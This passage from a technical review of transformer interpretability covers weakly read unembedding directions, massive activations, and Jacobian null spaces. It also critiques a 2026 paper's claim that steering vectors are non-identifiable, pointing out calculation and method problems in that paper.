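On NQ-Swap, the dark shuffle made the remembered answer and an unrelated but plausible answer more likely by almost the same amount, so it did not specifically push the models towards remembered facts. Kuleshova and colleagues conclude that without the dark components the models default to generally plausible answers.

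These findings are compatible with the result of Cancedda's exchange test, which measured loss on ordinary text. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that altering dark components in most middle layers has little effect on this loss. Copying random tokens depends far more on context than predicting an ordinary sentence does.

The difference between the two models may partly reflect the size of the intervention. Xu found that, with the final normalisation's gains left out of the unembedding, the weakest 5% of directions held 69% of the final normalised vector's squared length in base Qwen3-8B and 24% in base Llama-3.1-8B. If the middle layers are similar, a dark exchange replaces much more of the stream in Qwen than in Llama. The controls match the damage to ordinary text, not the amount replaced.

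The experiments also don't show which matrix reads the altered components. A change in layer 20 can affect attention and MLPs in later layers, and can also reach the unembedding directly through the residual stream. Repeating the shuffle while giving the unembedding the original dark components would separate the two routes. The direct route can't be ruled out, because even at the unembedding these directions matter more than their singular values suggest.

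### Small changes in the logits, large changes in the prediction

Xu tested the direct route in the ten models whose unembeddings the previous section described. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web passages of 128 tokens, using a third to compute an average final state and the other 1,024 for testing. In each test passage, Xu replaced the final state's component in the weakest 5% of the unembedding's directions with the average. For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces of equal dimension, rescaled so that every change had the same length. Xu held the normalisation's divisor fixed, which excludes the mechanism of the entropy neurons.

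As expected, the changes in the weakest directions moved the logits less than random changes did, with a squared distance 9% to 29% as large. Yet they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss on the actual next token several times as much on average. When Xu took the weakest directions from the unembedding without first centring it, changes in those directions altered the prediction 3.9 to 11.2 times as much as random changes did.

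The explanation lies in how the two measurements weight the tokens. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in the logit of token $t$, $p_t$ its original probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The squared distance between the old and new logits, ignoring any shift that all logits share, is

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2.$$

The change in the prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately

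$$K \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'} p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2$$

for small changes. Both formulas add up the same squared differences over all pairs of tokens. But $D$ counts every pair equally, and almost every pair includes an implausible token, while $K$ counts a pair only to the extent that both tokens are plausible.

In an example that Xu uses, a sentence about pouring milk can continue with "cup" or "glass". Suppose that a model gives each of them 50% and that its vocabulary has 1,000 tokens. Consider two singular directions:

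- Along $v$, the entry of "cup" is 1, that of "glass" is −1, and all others are 0. The singular value is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$.
- Along $w$, half of all tokens have the entry 1, including "cup" and "glass", and the other half have −1. The singular value is $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$.

A unit step along $v$ moves the logits much less than a unit step along $w$, but it changes the probabilities of "cup" and "glass" to 88% and 12%, while the step along $w$ leaves them tied. A singular value is an average over the vocabulary, so it can be small even when the logits of the few tokens that matter change by very different amounts.

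To find out whether real models resemble this example, Xu took the two most probable tokens for each passage and computed how much of the difference between their unembedding vectors lies in the weakest 5% of directions. For two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the expected share is about 2%, because the unembedding vectors vary little along those directions. For two tokens drawn in proportion to how often the model predicts them, the share was 7 to 11 times as high. For the two most probable tokens, it was 1.3 to 1.6 times the share for those frequency-weighted pairs. So most of the increase comes from which tokens the models commonly predict, and a smaller part is specific to the context.

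Two other tests support this explanation. Raising the softmax temperature spreads probability over more tokens, which should bring $K$ closer to $D$. At half the normal temperature, the prediction changed 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as under random changes, but at eight times the normal temperature it changed only 0.09 to 0.30 times as much. Xu also replaced a passage's weak component with that of another passage, chosen because its most likely next token was the first passage's second most likely. In nine of the ten models, this shifted the odds towards that token more than random replacements did. The result for Qwen3-8B was inconclusive.

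The effect varied widely between passages. For the median passage, replacing the weakest component raised the loss by almost as much as a random change of the same length, or slightly more, with a difference between −0.13 and 0.02 nats (units of natural logarithm) depending on the model. The tenth of passages with the largest differences accounted for 63% to 115% of the total difference, where a figure above 100% means that the differences for the remaining passages had a negative sum. In most of these top passages, the leading candidates differ strongly along the weakest directions. Replacing the weakest component changed the prediction more than a random change did in only 47% to 68% of passages.

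This may help reconcile the result with two earlier studies that Xu discusses. Hu and colleagues reported that removing the weakest directions preserves the top rankings of generated tokens, and Joshi and colleagues found task accuracy largely unchanged. Such measures can stay nearly constant while the average loss rises if most predictions are unaffected. But when Xu repeated the removal as Hu and colleagues define it in base Llama-3.1-8B, the original top token stayed first in only 47% of passages, compared with 68% after random removals of the same length.

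Removing the strongest 5% of directions raised the loss at least as much as removing the weakest 5% in nine of the ten models. The weakest directions still matter more than their singular values suggest, so deleting the smallest singular values is a poor way to compress an unembedding. At a fifth of the rank, this raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than deleting random directions did.

A truly negligible singular value is still unimportant. When Xu excluded the near-null directions of the two Qwen3 models, the factor for the change in the prediction rose from 3.5 to 7.7 in one model and from 4.1 to 8.5 in the other. These directions had been adding length to the change without affecting the prediction. GPT-2 small, which was not among the ten models, has about twelve such directions, so the result probably doesn't extend to them.

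Xu rescaled the random changes because the models' states vary unusually strongly along the most weakly read directions. In eight models, the weakest 5% of directions contributed 2.8 to 5.6 times as much to the states' squared length as a random subspace of the same size. Weakly read directions often have large values, and the most extreme case is inside the layers.

### Massive activations

Massive activations, introduced in the section on counting, are the few coordinates of the stream with values far larger than the rest. In the four models that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained, the largest values were between 280 and 3,920. Any later layer could in principle reduce these values by writing the negative, but the later layers don't. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to "read-blindness", meaning that the layers read the coordinates weakly but continue to add to them.

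If a matrix has score $s$ for a coordinate, as defined in the section on counting, its squared weight on that coordinate is $(1 - s)/s$ of the average. The highest median score, 0.78 for the value matrices, corresponds to 28%. The square root of that is 53%, so a unit change in the coordinate still moves the values about half as far as the same change in a typical coordinate. The table converts the median scores of the massive coordinates in the same way. Each score comes from the layer that reads the coordinate most weakly, so the percentages understate how strongly most layers read it.

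| Read-in matrices | Llama, 135M | Llama, 1.28B | Llama, 2.56B | Qwen3, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 43% | 33% | 28% | 32% |
| Query | 59% | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| Key | 79% | 82% | 89% | 69% |
| MLP gate and input | 52% | 59% | 69% | 61% |

The pattern resembles the attention sinks in LLaMA 2. The key matrices read the massive coordinates at close to average strength, and the value matrices read them most weakly. A sink requires this combination, and massive activations occur especially at the first token of a text. The two lines of research probably describe the same mechanism in different coordinates.

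Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also measure the fraction of a coordinate axis that lies in a matrix's approximate null space. The massive coordinates rank above most others on this measure even for the key matrices, which suggests that the key matrices read them weakly too. The rankings are informative, but the sizes of the fractions are hard to interpret. An orthogonal matrix has no approximate null space, so the fraction should be zero for every coordinate, yet the published value for orthogonal matrices is 0.50. The published figures have presumably been rescaled, so a value of 0.89 for the MLP matrices doesn't mean that 89% of an axis is nearly null.

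Weight decay can't explain the weak reading, because with a peak learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a decay strength of 0.01 and 20,000 steps, it would shrink a weight that received no gradient by at most 2%. Massive coordinates also tend to carry more energy than others even after normalisation, so the matrices must have learned to suppress a large signal. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also found that random changes to the value and MLP read-in weights for these coordinates tend to raise the loss more than changes to the weights for other coordinates, which suggests that the model depends on the suppression.

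Three retrained versions of the 1.28-billion-parameter model tested whether any one type of matrix is essential. In the first, the value matrices were fixed random orthogonal matrices. In the second, the value matrices were trained but had to remain orthogonal. In the third, the MLP's gate and input matrices were fixed with orthogonal columns. The constrained matrices in each version read every coordinate equally, up to rounding in the scores.

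| | Original | Values fixed | Values learned but orthogonal | MLP gate and input fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 33% | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| Query | 54% | 64% | 56% | 52% |
| Key | 82% | 82% | 82% | 59% |
| MLP gate and input | 59% | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Largest activation | 2,270 | 2,080 | 2,120 | 681 |
| Perplexity | 14.21 | 14.67 | 14.24 | 13.67 |

Massive activations survived in all three variants, and the matrices that remained free still read them weakly. For the most part, this weak reading persisted without increasing, which only partly supports Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that it moves to other matrices when one pathway is forced to read everything. When the value matrices had to read everything, the other matrices changed little, and the query matrices read the massive coordinates slightly more strongly. The clearest shift was in the last variant, where the key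 matrices dropped from 82% to 59%, but the value matrices rose from 33% to 45%. Each variant was also trained only once.

These models provide the closest published evidence that many read-in matrices of a transformer weakly read the same directions, but those directions are still far from null. If every matrix in a model read a massive coordinate as weakly as the table of converted scores allows, and the matrices were scaled to the same root mean square entry, one layer's matrices together would stretch that coordinate 74% to 81% as much as a typical coordinate, depending on the model. The key matrices and the large MLP matrices contribute most of this stretching.

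The calculation considers one coordinate at a time, but the layers could read a combination of several more weakly than any one of them. If a matrix's columns for two massive coordinates were exact opposites, it would read each coordinate normally but map equal values in the two to zero. This matters because the massive values at the first token might occur in nearly fixed proportions, so the layers would only have to suppress one combination. One could check by summing the Gram matrices of all later read-in matrices, including the unembedding, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not score. In these four models, the block of this sum for the massive coordinates has at most ten rows and columns, and its smallest eigenvalue would show how strongly the layers read the combination they read most weakly.

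## Null spaces on a single input compared with the joint kernel

In Llama-3.1-8B, the unembedding alone reads every direction of the residual stream at least faintly, so the joint kernel is trivial at every site. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state that the kernel of the map from activations to outputs fills 86–94% of activation space. They studied the instruction-tuned version of the same model and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The first claim is about the weights and the second is about the network's response to small changes on particular inputs, so they don't contradict each other. However, the 86–94% figure doesn't measure that response.

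### The Jacobian and three senses of "ignored"

Let $h$ be the stream vector at some site and position while the model processes an input $x$, and let $o(h)$ be the resulting logits. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the logits with respect to the coordinates of $h$. It has one row per token in the vocabulary and $d$ columns, and for a small vector $v$

$$o(h + v) \approx o(h) + J(x)\,v.$$

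The Jacobian depends on $x$ because the attention weights, the slopes of the activation functions and the normalisation divisors do. A direction $v$ can therefore be ignored in three senses:

- **By the weights:** $Wv = 0$ for every downstream read-in matrix $W$. These directions form the joint kernel.
- **To first order on one input:** $J(x)v = 0$.
- **On average over a dataset:** $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J(x_i)\,v = 0$.

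If the normalisation divisors are held fixed, a vector in the joint kernel has no effect for any input, so it also lies in the kernel of every Jacobian and of their average. However, a vector in the kernel of the average need not lie in the kernel of every Jacobian, and even one that does need not lie in the joint kernel.

A stream with four coordinates and no normalisation is enough to show this. Let an MLP have three neurons, where neuron $i$ reads coordinate $x_i$ and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 1)$, which is $x_i - 1$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. All three neurons write to the fourth coordinate, the only one the unembedding reads. The single logit is

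$$y = x_4 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - 1).$$

Before the MLP, the stacked matrix is the 4 × 4 identity, so the joint kernel is trivial. But on any one input the Jacobian is a single row, and its kernel has three dimensions, or 75% of the space:

| Stream vector | Jacobian |
|---|---|
| $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ |
| $(0, 2, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 1, 0, 1)$ |
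| $(0, 0, 2, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ |
| $(0, 0, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ |

A vector $v$ in all four kernels must have $v_4 = 0$ because of the last row, and then the other rows give $v_1 = v_2 = v_3 = 0$. So the four kernels share only the zero vector.

A direction in the kernel on one input can affect the output on another. Adding 0.5 to the second coordinate changes nothing on the first input but raises the logit by 0.5 on the second. The Jacobian also describes only small changes, so a larger change in the same direction can matter even on the first input, where adding 3 activates the second neuron and raises the logit by 2.

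Now suppose that no text pushes $x_3$ above 1. The third neuron then never activates, so the Jacobian on every real input has $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ in its kernel, although the weights still read that direction. A trivial joint kernel therefore doesn't prove that every direction affects the output in practice. A large enough change to the stream may activate such a neuron, but in a model with normalisation even that can fail, because normalisation bounds the neuron's input and the bias may be too negative. Two neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights would also make a direction irrelevant, because their contributions cancel exactly.

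The kernels on real inputs are thus compatible with a direction that matters elsewhere. If $J v = 0$ held at every possible stream vector, and not only at those that text produces, there would be no such gap. With the text and the other positions fixed, one could add up the small changes along the way:

$$o(h + cv) - o(h) = \int_0^c J(h + sv)\,v\,ds = 0.$$

The direction would then be exactly ignorable. As shown in the section on exact exceptions, a useful RMSNorm model has no such direction. So for every direction $v$ in Llama or Qwen, there is some stream vector at which even a small change along $v$ affects the logits.

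### The kernel on one input

How large should the kernel of $J(x)$ be in a real model? At a single position, a layer's Jacobian is the identity plus a term for what the layer writes, as *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) notes. Call that term $A_k$ for layer $k$. Later positions can't influence earlier ones, so the effect of the stream at the last position on the logits there is the unembedding times a product of square matrices:

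$$J(x) = W_U\, N\,(I + A_L)\cdots(I + A_{\ell+1}),$$

where $N$ is the Jacobian of the final normalisation, including its gains. The factor $I + A_k$ loses rank only if the layer exactly cancels some direction to first order. That requires its determinant to be zero, which is one equation and so an exceptional case.

The final normalisation loses a direction. Rescaling the stream vector doesn't change RMSNorm's output (ignoring $\epsilon$), so $N$ maps that vector to zero. If $W_U$ has full rank, if no gain is zero, and if no layer cancels a direction exactly, then the kernel of $J(x)$ has one dimension in an RMSNorm model and two in a LayerNorm model, where the mean direction is also null. The direction lost to rescaling differs between texts because the final stream vector differs. This direction is a real counterpart of the toy example, though it is far smaller than 86% of the space.

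The kernel's size also depends on which outputs one counts. With only $k$ logits or scores, the Jacobian has $k$ rows and its kernel has at least $d - k$ dimensions. For a single score, such as how formal a text sounds, the kernel has at least 4,095 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, whatever the weights are. Venkatesh and Kurapath define their Jacobian over the full vocabulary at the last position, which gives it many more outputs than the stream has dimensions, so restricting the outputs doesn't explain their figure.

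A large kernel could still appear numerically. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) plots the singular values of "detached" Jacobians for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models on one unfinished sentence about a bridge, and describes the spectra as having extremely low rank. These Jacobians treat some of the nonlinear factors as constants and start from the input embeddings instead of a middle layer. The spectra suggest that a few directions can dominate the response on one input. The number of directions that count as null depends on a threshold, as with the numerical ranks discussed earlier.

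### Where the 86–94% comes from

Venkatesh and Kurapath did not compute a Jacobian to get this figure. They collected activations on 200 prompts at three depths of each model, computed the covariance matrix of the activations, and counted its singular values above 0.01. They call the count the effective rank, and define the null-space fraction as $(d - \text{rank})/d$. The fractions they report do not follow from that formula:

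| Model and depth | Width $d$ | Effective rank | Reported fraction | Fraction from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one quarter | 4,096 | 57 | 94.3% | 98.6% |
| Llama, one half | 4,096 | 59 | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama, three quarters | 4,096 | 63 | 93.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen, one quarter | 2,048 | 139 | 86.1% | 93.2% |
| Qwen, one half | 2,048 | 127 | 87.3% | 93.8% |
| Qwen, three quarters | 2,048 | 116 | 88.4% | 94.3% |

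Every reported fraction equals $1 - \text{rank}/1000$, as if both models had a width of 1,000. This looks like a calculation error, and correcting it would make the claimed null spaces larger.

Using the covariance matrix is a more serious problem. A small singular value of the covariance marks a direction along which the activations hardly vary between prompts, but it doesn't measure how the model would respond if someone changed the stream along that direction. Suppose that activations in two dimensions vary only along the first coordinate, while the logit is 100 times the second. The covariance has rank 1, and its null direction is the only one that affects the output. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for averaged Jacobians: the directions to which the output is most sensitive can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily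 much of the variance in the activations.

The number of prompts also limits the count. Venkatesh and Kurapath define the activation as the vector at a prompt's last position. If each of the 200 prompts contributed one such vector, the covariance would have rank at most 199. The formula would then give at least 95.1% for Llama and 90.3% for Qwen, even if the models responded strongly to every direction.

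Within those limits, the result depends on the threshold, which the paper defines in two ways. The measurement uses a fixed cutoff of 0.01, while the proof defines effective rank with a cutoff of about 0.01 times the largest singular value. With a fixed cutoff, the count depends on the scale of the stream. Multiplying every vector written to the stream by 10 would leave an RMSNorm model's logits unchanged, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, but would multiply the covariance by 100 and could raise the count. Venkatesh and Kurapath report no other cutoffs, so one can't tell how much the count would change. They acknowledge that they haven't verified that the null space estimated from activations coincides with the Jacobian's.

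### Tests with perpendicular perturbations

A steering vector is added to the stream to change a model's behaviour, for example to make its writing more polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath built theirs by averaging the differences in activations across 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They argue that steering vectors are non-identifiable, meaning that infinitely many vectors have the same effect on behaviour. If $v_0$ lies in the kernel of the Jacobian, then adding it to a steering vector $v$ does not change the first-order effect of $v$.

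The proof writes the Jacobian as a function of the input but treats its kernel as the same for every input. The definition of equivalence requires two vectors to have the same effect on every prompt, so $v_0$ must lie in the kernel for every prompt.

One experiment steered layer 12 of Qwen and layer 16 of Llama towards formality, politeness or humour, using either $v$ alone or $v$ plus a random perpendicular component. It generated ten texts for each of 100 prompts and scored them from 0 to 1 using word lists and stylistic features. With ten random components, the average difference between the two conditions was 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama.

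This similarity may have an explanation that doesn't involve a null space. According to the method, the perturbed vector is about as long as $v$. Adding a perpendicular component always increases length, so either the component was short or the sum was rescaled. A short component would change little whether or not it lay in a null space.

They also steered with the perpendicular vector alone and report 95.6% to 101.5% of the original vector's efficacy. This counts against the proposed explanation, because a vector in the kernel should have no effect. If efficacy means the change from the unsteered score, the perpendicular vectors had nearly the full effect and so weren't in the kernel. If it is a ratio of raw scores, it could be near 100% because the scores hardly responded to steering or were already close to their maximum. Venkatesh and Kurapath mention ceiling effects.

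A test on the logits avoids the scoring problem. For five traits in each model, it measured how far the next-token logits moved when a perpendicular vector $v_\perp$ of the same length as $v$ was added. This moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as adding $v$ to the unsteered model had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. A vector in the kernel would not have moved them. If 86–94% of the dimensions were null, a random vector would have only about 24% to 37% of its length outside the null space. Some of the movement could be a shift shared by all logits, which doesn't change the softmax output, but the published distances don't show how much.

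Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different ratio, which compares adding $v_\perp$ to $v$ with replacing $v$ by a random vector $v_{\text{rand}}$ of the same length:

$$R = \frac{\lVert o(v) - o(v + v_\perp) \rVert}{\lVert o(v) - o(v_{\text{rand}}) \rVert},$$

where $o(v)$ now stands for the logits after steering with $v$. They found values from 0.47 to 0.73 and conclude that perpendicular perturbations are less disruptive than random ones. But the two changes have different sizes. The numerator reflects a change of length $\lVert v \rVert$, while in the denominator the model loses $v$ and gains a nearly perpendicular vector, a change of about $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert v \rVert$. If the logits responded equally to every direction, $R$ would be about 0.71. The five values for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73, so they fit a model with no null space at all. Llama's values are lower, mostly because $v$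 itself moves its logits more than a perpendicular vector does.

The tests do support the more modest conclusion that many different vectors can produce similar scores on a coarse measure of behaviour. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't show that the model represents the trait along that direction. The similar scores don't require a large kernel in the full logits. The paper appeared at an ICLR 2026 workshop, and no one seems to have published a reply.

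### Combining many inputs

Venkatesh and Kurapath also argue that more prompts wouldn't remove the ambiguity. They correctly state that the directions invisible on all $N$ prompts are the intersection of the individual kernels, which is also the kernel of

$$\sum_{i=1}^N J(x_i)^\top J(x_i).$$

This is the Gram identity from the section on counting, with Jacobians in place of read-in matrices. They assert that the intersection doesn't shrink as prompts are added, because all prompts probe the same output subspace. Their illustration assumes that every prompt measures the same 139 coordinates of Qwen's stream, an assumption they didn't test. In the toy model, four inputs reduced the intersection to zero. In a real model, even the direction that the final normalisation loses changes with the text. Computing the Gram sum for a few hundred prompts and finding its smallest eigenvalues would test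 the claim directly.

Averaging the Jacobians can miss a direction that affects the output, because positive and negative responses cancel. If a direction raises a logit by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average Jacobian maps it to zero, even though it changes the logit on every input. The sum of Gram matrices does not map it to zero.

Such averages are the basis of the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026 to translate stream vectors into tokens. It averages, over many texts, the effect of a small change to the stream on the final-layer stream at later positions. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses the singular values of an averaged Jacobian at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to divide the stream into "live" directions, which have the largest values, and "quiet" ones. A quiet direction may have little effect on any input, or it may have large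 effects on individual inputs that cancel in the average.

Ostrow and colleagues measure this cancellation with context coherence, which is the length of the average response to a direction divided by the average length of the responses in individual contexts. It is 1 when the responses agree and 0 when they cancel completely. To vary it, they designed a prediction task in which a separate symbol indicates whether an observed state has been flipped. For an ideal predictor, flipping the state half the time gives a context coherence of 0, even though the observation is informative every time. Small transformers trained on the task had a coherence well above 0, so their responses cancelled only partially.
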